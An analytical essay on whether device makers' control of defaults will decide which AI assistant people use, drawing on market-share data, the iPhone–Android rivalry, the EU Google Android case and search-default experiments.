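# Will the device decide which AI assistant people use? The case for it, and the comparison with iPhone and Android

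## The argument that the device decides the assistant

An AI assistant is a general-purpose program that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks, such as drafting a message or booking a table. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, has the most users. OpenAI's finance chief told CNBC in November 2026 that 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Its main rivals are Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic, Copilot from Microsoft, Meta AI from the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, Siri AI from Apple and Alexa from Amazon.

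These companies reach people in different ways. Apple makes the iPhone and the Mac, and their operating systems. Google develops Android, the operating system on most other phones, and sells Pixel phones. Microsoft makes Windows. Amazon sells Echo speakers and Fire tablets. Meta sells smart glasses and headsets, but it reaches more people through the social apps they already have on their phones. OpenAI and Anthropic so far sell no devices and control no operating system, though OpenAI plans to make devices. People get ChatGPT and Claude by opening a website or installing an app.

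One view is that people will use whichever assistant comes with their device. Webster (2026) writes in *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be Your Smartphone* that "the phone you carry determines the AI you use." EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* makes a similar case based on the products each company already has. Gemini is built into Google Search, Gmail, Android and Chrome; Copilot into Windows and Microsoft 365; and Meta AI into Instagram and Messenger. OpenAI has no product of comparable reach in which to put ChatGPT. The obvious precedent is the smartphone market, which came to be divided between two device ecosystems, iPhone and Android. A device ecosystem is the hardware, operating system, app store, accounts and services that one company runs or coordinates.

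Not everyone who finds this view plausible expects Apple to dominate. EMARKETER's *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026) lists Apple's advantages as billions of devices already in use and close ties to the personal data on them. Yet EMARKETER analyst Gadjo Sevilla described the new Siri as "less of a takeover, but more like a fork in the road", because Apple is building features for its own users instead of competing in the broader assistant market.

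### What a phone maker controls

New Android phones usually come with the Gemini app *preinstalled*, meaning that it was put on the phone before sale. The *default* is the option that applies unless the owner changes it, such as the assistant that opens when the owner holds down the side button. A Samsung phone can come with both Samsung's Bixby and Google's Gemini, but only one of them opens with the button. Android allows only one app at a time to hold the role of assistant. Voss explains on a personal blog that a long press, the words "Hey Google" and a request from another app all go to the app that holds this role. *Bundling* means supplying two products together, so that a buyer who pays for a phone gets an assistant with it and never sees a separate price.

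The operating system also controls what an assistant can do once it is on the phone. *System-level access* is permission to hear a wake word, read the screen or act inside other apps. An assistant with this access can see the restaurant page on the screen, make the booking and put it in the calendar. Without it, the user has to open the assistant's app and paste the page in. System-level access can also give the assistant *personal context*, meaning a user's messages, mail, calendar, location and screen content. EMARKETER's *Gemini Intelligence rewrites the rules of apps, attention, and discovery* says that Google's data about its users lets it build features that seem to anticipate what they want, but that the drawback is sweeping access to their mail, files and calendars.

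A *switching cost* is the money, effort, data or habit that a user gives up by changing to another product. Someone who leaves the iPhone for Android has to buy some apps again, move years of photos and learn new gestures. *Lock-in* occurs when such costs keep people who would otherwise leave. An owner might prefer a different phone but keep the iPhone because the family's group chat runs on Apple's iMessage. *Multihoming* is using two or more competing products at the same time. Few people do this with phones, but they can easily keep ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same phone.

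### The argument step by step

With these terms in hand, the case for the device runs as follows.

1. The leading assistants handle everyday requests about equally well. This is an empirical claim, and tests and user surveys bear on it directly.
2. When products are about equally good, people use the one that takes the least effort. This is empirical as well. It is a claim about behavior, and the history of earlier defaults, such as search engines, is evidence for or against it.
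3. The device maker decides which assistant takes the least effort, because it controls the default, system-level access and personal context. This too is empirical, but it describes an arrangement that regulators can change.
4. So the device maker's assistant becomes people's main assistant, the one to which they take most of their tasks. This is the inference from the other three.

The inference assumes, without showing it, that the device maker has an assistant as good as everyone else's, which is a separate question for Apple, Amazon and each of the others. It also assumes that pressing the phone maker's button always takes the least effort, which may be wrong for somebody who has talked to ChatGPT for two years. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, points out that repeated use builds up conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded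 files with one provider, which makes leaving harder. The difficulty of switching can protect an independent app just as it protects a phone, and it may matter a good deal which company reached the user first.

Similar quality could also lead to different outcomes. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, reason that if assistants become interchangeable, larger platforms would absorb companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as they did standalone word processors. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, start from a similar premise but expect several assistants to survive, since people who find them interchangeable can keep two or three. They disagree about whether people who see little difference between products will use the most readily available one or several.

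### How similar the assistants are

The best direct evidence of how users judge assistants is a survey by Awan and colleagues, which collected 388 responses in late 2025 and asked people to rate each assistant they had used in the past six months. Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek were rated highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. The respondents came mainly from Reddit technology forums and professional networks, and about four in five used an assistant daily, so they are experienced judges but not typical phone owners.

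Their reasons for choosing an assistant differed more than their ratings did. They chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, DeepSeek on other people's recommendation and Grok for its content policy. None of those reasons is a default on a phone, but the survey covered enthusiasts, the group in which defaults would be expected to matter least. People who had started with ChatGPT also rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Some of that gap is probably self-selection, since people who come from a competitor may be harder to please, but habit probably contributes too. If so, satisfaction partly reflects which assistant people used first, which in most cases was ChatGPT.

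An assistant on a phone has to operate apps as well as answer questions. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use phone apps through the graphical interface, as a person would. On a set of Chinese apps, four leading models scored within 1.5 percentage points of one another. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed 60.1% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.4% and GPT-5.5 58.7%. Their scores differed much more on individual apps. In the messaging app WeChat, Gemini 3 Pro completed 81% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 44%, while on the video platform Bilibili GPT-5.5 completed 90% and Claude 63%. The WeChat scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so the gap there may be only six tasks, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

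Newer versions have since replaced all four models, and the success rates have probably risen. The gap between generations should last longer than those particular scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, completed 21% of the same tasks, about a third of what its successors managed. The leading models perform similarly at any given time, but a device maker that shipped a model one generation behind would be offering a much less capable assistant.

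Assistants also make things up, or "hallucinate", when they do not know the answer. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, hallucinations and content filtering were among the most common complaints across all the assistants. A user who is tired of invented answers cannot count on escaping them by switching.

One assistant may still guess more often than another, which could matter a great deal to someone asking about a drug dose or the last train home. But a confident guess looks just like a correct answer, so most people will learn late or never that their assistant was guessing, and the difference will do little to stop them from choosing by convenience.

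The premise of similar capability seems roughly right for everyday questions among the leading models. It is much less certain for some of the assistants that the argument is about, because Awan and colleagues did not list Siri or Alexa, and *APPSim-Bench* scores models rather than the products that phone makers ship.

### Why published market shares disagree

If the device decides which assistant people use, market shares should eventually reflect it. At present, published figures barely agree on the leader's share.

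In December 2025 ChatGPT had 78.5% of the daily users of seven assistants' phone apps, according to data that Cohen and colleagues took from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app and web use. In May 2026 the same firm put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, EMARKETER reports. Much of ChatGPT's apparent loss of two fifths of its share in five months comes from a change of measure. Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that Apptopia, a competing tracker, already had ChatGPT at 45.3% of the app market in early 2026, and a third of the market did not change hands in the few weeks between December and that estimate.

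*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Sensor Tower's summary of its own report, bases the lower figure on True Audience, the firm's count of unique users across mobile apps and the web. ChatGPT's share on this measure first fell below half in March 2026. International Business Times calls the 46.4% a share of the app market, which leaves out the web. True Audience counts a person who asks Gemini one question a month the same as a person who asks ChatGPT fifty a day. Counting daily users is a stricter test, because it favors an assistant that people open out of habit. Huang reports that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini, so any count of users will make ChatGPT look smaller than a measure of time spent would.

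Web traffic is a third measure. The analytics firm Similarweb counts visits to the assistants' websites, not use of their apps. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports Similarweb's figures for spring 2026, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* updates them to late May. The 52.7% is six points above Sensor Tower's figure for the same month. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique visitors to only the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites.

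The highest recent figure comes from counting sessions, so every return visit adds to the total. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions on web and app in September 2026, out of 76 billion across six chatbots.

Unlike traffic data, surveys can show which assistant a person mainly relies on. For 58% of the American users Zou surveyed in June 2026, that was ChatGPT.

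| What the measure counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of seven phone apps | December 2025 | 78.5% | 12.5% | about 0.5% | Cohen and colleagues |
| App market share, by Apptopia | early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – | Nolan |
| Visits to websites | spring 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | nearly 8% | The Decoder |
| Unique users, apps and web | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | EMARKETER |
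| Main assistant, US users | June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | Zou |
| Sessions, web and app, six chatbots | September 2026 | over 81% | – | – | EconoTimes |

Multihoming accounts for part of the spread. In the survey, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so most must have used both. If each person is counted once for every assistant they used, ChatGPT's share of the total across the eight assistants listed is only 29%. For the same people in the same month, ChatGPT's share is therefore 86% when measured by who used it, 58% by who mainly relied on it, and 29% by its portion of all user relationships. Sensor Tower's figure seems to be of the last kind. It reports 1.1 billion ChatGPT users and a 46.4% market share, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion, presumably with a person who uses two assistants counted twice.

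All these measures miss some of the built-in use that the device argument predicts. They mostly count apps that people open and websites that people visit, rather than questions to Siri from the lock screen, summaries that Copilot writes inside Word, or answers from Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that phone-app data probably understate Google's use, because Gemini is also built into Search, Chrome and Workspace. Zou's list includes Copilot and Meta AI, however people reach them, but leaves out Siri and Alexa. An iPhone owner who asks Siri for everything and has never installed a chatbot would not be counted in any of the rows above.

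Low shares for Apple or Amazon are therefore weak evidence against the argument, and in most of these figures the two companies have no share. The trends are more useful, because a constant gap in measurement cannot produce them. On Apptopia's measure, ChatGPT's share has fallen since January 2025, when it was 69.1%. On Similarweb's, it fell from 77.6% in a year. Gemini gained on both. Huang attributes Gemini's gains in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea to its integration with Android and its place across Google's other services, which fits the device argument. Claude's growth does not fit, because it was the fastest of any challenger in 2026 and Anthropic has no phone, operating system, search engine or social network.

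The companies that own devices have not gained share steadily, either. International Business Times reports that by autumn Gemini's share of chatbot web traffic had fallen from a mid-year peak to about 25%, ChatGPT had regained some ground, and Claude had reached 11.7% in October. In the United States, Claude's 14.8% of visits came close to Gemini's 16.5%. A phone maker's advantages count least on the web, so Google may have done better on phones over the same months than it did there.

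### An operating system or an app

People can switch assistants quickly, as one episode in Huang's data shows. In March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, the rate at which Americans deleted the ChatGPT app peaked at roughly three times the average. Many of them appear to have moved to Claude, whose maker had turned down a partnership with the Pentagon, and for five days Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT. People change phones more slowly. A new phone costs hundreds of dollars, moving everything over takes a weekend, and most owners wait until the old one wears out.

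The people who left in March were reacting to news about AI companies, though, whereas the device argument is mainly about people who never think about assistants and press whatever button is there. For them, an assistant already resembles an operating system in some ways. It comes with the phone, only one can hold the assistant role, and it becomes more useful with each message and appointment it can read. An assistant is still an ordinary app for people who keep ChatGPT and Claude in a folder on the home screen.

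The dispute over devices is about whether, for most people, an assistant will be more like an operating system or an app. If it is like an operating system, people choose it once, when they buy the device, and Apple and Google start with nearly every phone owner in the world. If it is like an app, people can add or drop it at any time, and the side button is a head start that a better or more familiar rival can overcome.

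## How iPhone and Android came to share the smartphone market

When Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, phones that could send email and open web pages already existed. Most ran Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones, or BlackBerry's own software. MobiLoud's *Android vs iOS Market Share* (2026) gives figures from StatCounter, a firm that measures web traffic. In 2009, Symbian phones still produced the largest share of the world's mobile web traffic, about 39%, compared with 38% for iPhones, 9% for BlackBerry phones and less than 3% for Android phones. By 2018, Android phones and iPhones together produced almost 98% of that traffic.

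The two systems that survived came from opposite strategies. Apple made both the phone and its operating system, iOS, and let no other manufacturer use iOS. Google bought Android's original developer in 2005, published the source code of each new version and charged manufacturers nothing for it. Samsung, HTC, Motorola and later many Chinese companies could therefore sell Android phones at prices that Apple never tried to match. Google made its money from search advertising. The European Commission explained in *Antitrust* (2018), its announcement of a decision against Google, that the company saw early that people would move from desktop computers to phones and wanted them to keep using Google Search.

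Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google opened a store for Android three months later. From then on, anyone choosing a phone was also choosing which apps they could run.

### How apps and users attracted each other

A product has an *indirect network effect* when its users attract complements, such as apps, that make it more valuable and so attract more users. A bank with a million customers who carry iPhones has good reason to write an iPhone app. The app gives the bank's other customers a reason to buy an iPhone, and each new iPhone owner gives other developers slightly more reason to write iPhone apps.

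In theory this loop should end with a single winner. Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin (2020), in *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition*, call that expectation a "folk theorem" and show what it assumes. A developer's profit on a platform is μU − C, where U is the number of users, μ the profit from each user and C the fixed cost of writing the app. Each unit of apps raises the platform's value to a user by γ. If two equal platforms share a market and one gains some users by chance, developers follow and their apps bring in more users. If that second gain is larger than the first, the market "tips" to one platform. Tipping is more likely when the product of γ, μ and the total number of users is larger, so big markets should tip most readily. Yet the United States, the biggest app market, had stayed split between iPhone and Android for years.

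Bresnahan and colleagues resolve the puzzle by dropping the assumption that all apps are alike. If a share r of a platform's U owners want an app, the developer's profit is μrU − C, and the app is worth writing only if r is greater than C/(μU). For example, an app that costs $100,000 to write for each platform and earns $1 per user needs 100,000 users to break even, which is one in a thousand owners on a platform with 100 million but one in twenty on a platform with two million. The large platform already has every popular app, so ten million more owners would bring it only apps that almost nobody wants. The small platform can lose a popular app whenever its number of owners dips.

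Bresnahan and colleagues estimate from data on American apps that 1% more users would raise the total value of the apps on either platform by only about 0.02%. The split between iPhone and Android would become unstable only if a 1% change in that value changed demand for iPhones by more than 25%, which is hard to imagine. A third platform about as large as Microsoft's phone platform at its peak would be much closer to collapse. Two large systems can therefore coexist for a long time while a small third one fails, even though the same feedback between users and apps affects all three.

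The model fits small countries less well. Bresnahan and colleagues calculate that a market one-sixth the size of the United States would be far closer to tipping to a single platform, and many countries do mostly use Android. But in Denmark, which has only about six million people, the iPhone accounts for 62.6% of mobile traffic according to MobiLoud, far from a monopoly. Developers write most popular apps for the whole world, so Danes can use apps that earned back their costs in America.

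Developers also earn more from each iPhone owner, which helps to explain why they stayed after Android overtook the iPhone in number of users. In the model's terms, a high μ makes up for a smaller U. MobiLoud reports that people spent $117 billion in Apple's App Store in 2025 and $49 billion in Google Play, although Android has more than twice as many users. Chinese Android phones use other stores, so the gap per owner is smaller than those figures suggest, but still wide.

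### Why Windows Phone and BlackBerry failed

Microsoft launched Windows Phone in 2010, when its software ran most of the world's office computers. Three years later, the phone still lacked official apps from Instagram, Snapchat, Uber, Dropbox, Pinterest and Airbnb, according to a list by The Next Web (2013). Microsoft had written its own YouTube app, but Google, which owns YouTube and Android, was blocking it. A company with a popular service can thus weaken a competing platform by withholding the service, even if the platform has enough users to justify an app.

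Windows Central's *Coming and going, Part I* describes the loop running in reverse for Microsoft's phones. Developers stayed away because there were too few users, and users stayed away partly because apps were missing. Microsoft's hundreds of millions of PC users did not move to its phones. In October 2017 the Microsoft executive Joe Belfiore said that new features and hardware for the phones were no longer a priority. Fortune (2017) reported that he had already switched to another system for its wider choice of apps and hardware. By then Microsoft had written off $7.6 billion on the phone business it bought from Nokia in 2014.

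BlackBerry's failure needs a different explanation, because BlackBerry already had many users. It accounted for 37% of the smartphones in use in Britain in 2011, second only to the iPhone, according to data compiled by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in *Appendix A* (2025). Its worldwide share fell from 17% in 2010 to 1% in 2015. Developers had good reason to write apps for that many users, so a shortage of apps is unlikely to have started the decline, though it must have made recovery harder.

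Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, gives a more convincing account in *Integration and Android*, written after a Google phone launch in August 2024. He argues that BlackBerry's specialties, email and messaging, became ordinary apps on a more capable and more expensive computer. BlackBerry's large installed base (the devices already in use) did little to protect it against a product that did a BlackBerry's job and many others.

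### Shares today and how often owners switch

The table shows each system's share of mobile web traffic, using StatCounter figures reported by MobiLoud. Traffic roughly indicates which phones people use, including those they bought years ago.

| Year | World: Android | World: iOS | World: others | US: iOS | US: Android | US: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.7% | 37.5% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
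| 2012 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 46.0% | 50.1% | 41.1% | 8.8% |
| 2015 | 66.3% | 20.9% | 12.8% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 76.9% | 20.9% | 2.2% | 54.9% | 44.8% | 0.3% |
| January–September 2026 | 68.5% | 31.3% | 0.1% | 59.8% | 40.1% | 0.1% |

Apple's share is smaller when measured by sales. In the third quarter of 2026, 74% of phones sold worldwide were Android phones and 21% were iPhones, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). In the United States, the iPhone had 54% and Android 46%. Apple's share of quarterly sales also rises and falls with its launches. Its American share was 69% at the end of 2025 and 51% by the following spring. The traffic figures are steadier and probably reflect that each iPhone stays in use longer, so they are a better measure of which system people have.

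The remaining 5% of world sales belongs to HarmonyOS, from the Chinese company Huawei. In mainland China it took 22% of sales in the third quarter, ahead of the iPhone's 18%. According to MobiLoud, the latest version of HarmonyOS contains no Android code. A third system can therefore still win part of the market, but Huawei did so in a country where Google's app store does not operate and local developers could supply apps instead.

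The best data on switching come from Britain. For the *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025), which the CMA commissioned, the research firm Accent wrote to a random sample of households and received answers from 2,851 smartphone owners. When they got their current phone, 13% of previous Android users moved to an iPhone, and 4% of previous iPhone users moved to Android. Across both groups, 8% switched.

These rates are low for a single purchase but add up over many purchases. About half of the iPhone owners in the survey had owned an Android phone at some point, and about a third of the Android owners had owned an iPhone. Switching has not clearly become rarer. In the CMA's earlier *Appendix D*, based on a 2022 survey, 8% of iPhone buyers had switched from Android and 5% of Android buyers had switched from the iPhone. The comparable figures in 2025 were 11% and 5%.

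American loyalty figures are harder to interpret. MacRumors' *iPhone Loyalty Rate Climbs to 87% as Switching to Android Slows* (2026) reports a rate from the research firm CIRP, which surveys people who have just bought an iPhone and counts how many already had one. The survey leaves out anyone who gave up an iPhone for a Samsung, so the 87% cannot show how many owners stay. The survey does show that 12% of buyers in the March 2026 quarter came from Android, within the range of 11–15% that CIRP (2026) gives for recent years.

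Fortune (2013) reported the same firm's finding that 20% came from Android and 26% from basic phones in the year to June 2013. Apple and Android manufacturers were still competing for millions of people without a smartphone. Now they mostly sell replacements to people who already have photos, apps and habits on one system.

Low switching can reflect satisfaction as well as lock-in. Accent asked people who had kept the same system why they stayed. Only 11% of the iPhone owners had considered leaving, and half of those gave a barrier to switching, such as the fear of losing photos and messages, as their main reason for staying. If only that half are counted as locked in, they make up about one in twenty of the iPhone owners who stayed. But a barrier can also stop people from considering a move at all, and 37% of the iPhone owners who had never considered one also named a barrier as their main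 reason. Including them raises the share to nearly two in five. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because some of the people in this second group would have stayed even without the barrier.

Among Android owners who had considered switching, 42% stayed mainly because they thought the iPhone was too expensive. People who did switch, in either direction, generally found it easy, although 19% had difficulty transferring their data. This is only limited evidence that switching is easy, because the people who expected the most trouble presumably hadn't switched.

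### How Google kept control of a free system

Android's published code covers the basic functions of a phone but does not include Google's own apps. One of these is the Play Store, where Android owners outside China get most of their apps. Manufacturers told the European Commission that they needed the Play Store because buyers expected it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves. Google could therefore give away the operating system and set its conditions in the Play Store license.

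The Commission objected to three of those conditions in July 2018:

- A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to preinstall Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- It had to promise not to sell a single device running a version of Android that Google had not approved, known as a "fork".
- Google shared advertising revenue with some large manufacturers and network operators on condition that they preinstalled no competing search engine on an agreed range of devices.

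The rule against forks shows how the conditions reinforced one another. Amazon had built a fork called Fire OS, and the Commission found that Google's terms kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with it. A manufacturer that tried Fire OS on one model would have risked losing the Play Store on all its other models. Forks could also have given phone owners rival search engines. The app loop already discouraged competing versions of Android, and the contracts blocked one of the few ways to overcome that.

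The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. On appeal, the EU's General Court overturned the part of the decision about revenue sharing in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, but upheld the rest. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Google maintained throughout that Android gives people choice (Horne, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*, 2026).

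The judges accepted that people have a "status quo bias" toward preinstalled apps, and held that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained why people used its apps. The judgment is good evidence that preinstallation affects use. But EU law did not require the Commission to work out what would have happened without the agreements, so the judgment is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

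The smartphone case also suggests that the device maker does not always decide what people use. Samsung designs, builds and sells its phones, but Google's contracts determined much of what buyers found on them. Google did not depend on Android winning, either. It pays Apple under an agreement that made Google the default search engine on the iPhone, so a customer who left Android would probably still search with Google.

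### Why Apple kept the expensive end of the market

Around 2010, many commentators expected Android to take nearly the whole smartphone market. They reasoned from the personal computer, where Microsoft had licensed one operating system to many manufacturers and reduced Apple's Mac to a small niche. The business scholar Clayton Christensen had generalized this pattern, arguing that a company that designs all the parts together has the advantage only until the product is good enough, after which specialists who make interchangeable parts can sell it for less. On this view, Android manufacturers would offer more innovation at lower prices, and developers would eventually abandon the iPhone.

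Thompson disputed the forecast in 2013 and has since given several reasons for its failure. One is that the comparison with the PC got the order of events wrong. Microsoft's DOS, on which Windows ran, had users and software before the Mac appeared in 1984, whereas the iPhone had users and developers before Android. Another is that companies bought most early PCs and compared prices and specifications, but people buy phones for themselves and will pay for one that works smoothly. A product is also worse to use when its parts are made separately, and Thompson argues that Christensen's theory left this out because nobody could measure it.

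The phone also never became good enough for buyers to stop caring about improvements, at least at the expensive end. As it replaced the camera and the music player, each new function again favored companies that could design hardware and software together. Thompson points out that Apple's strongest premium competitors, Samsung and Huawei, make many of their own components. Stratechery's *Apple’s 50 Years of Integration*, published in March 2026, adds that Apple's own chips gave the iPhone a lasting lead in performance.

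Integration was not enough by itself. Thompson notes that Nokia, BlackBerry's maker RIM and Palm also combined their own hardware and software, and the iPhone displaced all three. Google's Pixel phones have been fully integrated since 2016, yet by 2024 they had only about 5% of the American market and 1% of the world's. Thompson attributes the Pixel's weakness to timing, because Apple and Samsung had divided the premium market before it existed. That seems right, but it implies that the early start mattered at least as much as the integration. The model by Bresnahan and colleagues also explains Apple's survival without assuming that the iPhone was better. In the model, neither system could easily drive the other out once both had enough users to attract every popular app.

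Both forecasts came partly true, since most smartphones run Android but Apple receives much of the revenue. MobiLoud cites Counterpoint's estimate that Apple shipped about a fifth of the world's smartphones in the second quarter of 2026 and received 49% of smartphone revenue. The iPhone's share of use has also risen since 2018, although this year's jump is partly due to a memory chip shortage that has hurt cheap Android phones most.

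Thompson extends the argument to AI, reasoning that however good it becomes, "you still need to access it with a device". But he also notes in the same essay that Apple's cheapest laptop runs a browser and an AI chat program just as a Windows machine does, which leaves buyers free to pick either machine. People need a device to use AI, but they do not have to use its maker's assistant, just as they do not have to use its maker's browser.

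### Whether the phone also decided the apps

Comparisons with the iPhone and Android often merge two claims. The first is that ecosystems determined which operating system people had. This is almost true by definition, since a phone comes with an operating system and few owners can replace it. The second is that ecosystems determined which apps people used. The evidence for this is mixed. Most popular apps run on both systems, so people could choose them separately from the phone.

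Some of the strongest evidence for the second claim comes from the Commission's case. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android phones, where it was preinstalled. On Windows phones, where people had to download Google's app, it handled less than 25%, and Microsoft's Bing handled more than 75%. The few people still buying Windows phones in 2016 may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points in the use of the world's most popular search engine.

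A default app can attract many users even when it is poor, as Apple's maps did. The iPhone had come with Google's maps since 2007, but in September 2012 Apple replaced them with its own, which put some towns in the wrong place. Within ten days Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologized and suggested using competitors' maps in the meantime. Google Maps returned as a download that December. Even so, the measurement firm comScore estimated that 35 million Americans used Apple's maps on their iPhones in September 2013, The Guardian reported that November. Over the same year Google Maps lost more than 20 million American phone users. Besides having its icon on the screen, Apple's app had the advantage of opening when users tapped an address in a message.

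On PCs, the preinstalled browser lost. Every new Windows computer came with Microsoft's Internet Explorer when Google released Chrome in 2008, and by StatCounter's count Chrome overtook it worldwide in 2012. Microsoft introduced a new browser, Edge, in 2015, but Chrome has kept roughly two-thirds of desktop browsing worldwide, and Edge has less than 15%. Chrome was faster than Internet Explorer, and Windows let people make it the default for every link they opened. Google could also advertise it on the most visited page on the web. A company without such a page would have had a harder time, so Chrome's success shows that defaults can lose but is weaker evidence that any good app can beat them.

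Spotify competed with Apple without owning an operating system or search engine. When Apple launched Apple Music in 2015 and put it on every iPhone, Spotify already had millions of listeners with playlists and listening histories. Spotify reported 281 million paying subscribers in autumn 2025. Apple last published a figure for Apple Music in 2019, when it had more than 60 million subscribers. We can't tell from these figures which service leads on the iPhone, because the dates differ and Spotify also sells to Android owners. But Spotify's example shows that a subscription app can survive for a decade against a preinstalled competitor when its users would lose something by leaving.

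Three well-known apps are a small sample, and people remember the dramatic cases. In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) studied 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market that outside developers already served. Apple released a separate app, such as Translate, in ten cases and built the function into iOS in the other twelve. Leyden used similar apps on Google Play, which Apple's entry did not directly affect, to estimate what would have happened if Apple had stayed out. About 22% fewer new competitors appeared after Apple entered, but the number of apps that left did not detectably rise.

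Existing apps even gained user ratings faster on average, a rough sign of demand, although the closest substitutes for Apple's product did not. Many markets showed no effect. When Apple built a function into iOS, outside developers raised their prices about twelve times as much as when it released a separate app, and fewer of them offered their apps free. Leyden suggests that a free Apple product takes over the ad-supported part of the market, leaving other developers to sell to people willing to pay.

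Outside developers may have fared worse on Android. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023), using Sensor Tower data, found that Apple's own apps helped other developers, whereas a new Google app reduced the number of people using competing apps on Android. Neither study measures how many people took up the platform owner's product, so neither shows how often a default beats its competitors. In Leyden's data, Apple's arrival discouraged newcomers much more clearly than it drove out apps that people already used.

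## What default settings did for search engines

Search engines show the effect of a default more directly than maps or browsers do. When someone types a search into a browser's address bar, the browser uses one search engine, usually the one the browser's maker chose. Changing it in the settings is free and takes about a minute. Economists have run experiments that changed the default for some people and not for others, and regulators in several countries have intervened on millions of phones.

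### A simple model of switching

Suppose a device comes with one product and a rival is better by an amount g. Switching to the rival takes some effort, c, measured on the same scale as g. This is easier for some people than for others, so let c be spread evenly across users from 0 to 10. A user switches if c is less than g, so the share who switch is g/10 and the share who keep the default is 1 − g/10.

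If the rival is only slightly better (g = 1), 90% of users keep the default. If g = 6, only 40% do. Nobody would have had a reason to leave the better product if it had been the default from the start, so making it the default raises its share by 90 percentage points when g = 1 (from 10% to 100%) but by only 40 points when g = 6. A default matters most when the products are nearly alike, which is why the device argument begins with the claim that assistants are about equally good. Users also lose least in that case, since each person who stays with the default gives up a gain of 1 instead of 6.

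The result changes if people can add the rival and keep the default too. Suppose adding takes a fifth of the effort of switching, so that the effort is spread evenly from 0 to 2 across users. With g = 1, half of all users would add the rival, while only a tenth would have switched to it. With g = 6, everyone would add it. The rival does not have to be better overall. Someone who would never replace the default might add a product that writes better letters and still ask the default about the weather. The default would keep almost all its users but lose part of their use, and it might no longer be the product they relied on most.

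The model also assumes that people know how good the rival is and that they think about the choice at all. Someone who has never tried the rival can only guess at g, and someone who never thinks about the choice keeps the default, whatever g is. If a third of users never think about it, a rival with g = 6 attracts 40% of users instead of 60%.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

Market-share data don't show whether people use Google because they prefer it, because they never thought about the choice, or because they wrongly believe that Microsoft's Bing is bad. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these reasons, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a computer, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover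 the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% searched mainly with Google at the start.

The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

- **Active choice.** These people had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then received instructions for setting it.
- **Paid trial.** These people received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. Afterwards they had to make the same active choice.
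- **Changed default.** These people received an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back.
- **Control.** These people received instructions about bookmarks instead.

More than half of the Google users in the study gave the browser's default as a reason for using Google, yet only 1.2% of the active-choice group moved to Bing when they had to choose a search engine. That group had just 149 people, but a large effect would still have been visible.

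Offering money got many more people to switch to Bing. Bing's share of searches during the two weeks was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many Google users evidently cared little which engine they used, but a sizable minority would not give up Google even for $25.

When the payments ended and the paid-trial group had to choose again, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. They differed from the active-choice group only in having used Bing for two weeks. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Respondents could give both answers, so the experiment does not cleanly separate learning that a product is good from getting used to it.

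In the changed-default group, 81% took the $10. Among them, Bing's share fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or had not bothered, and 38% said they preferred it.

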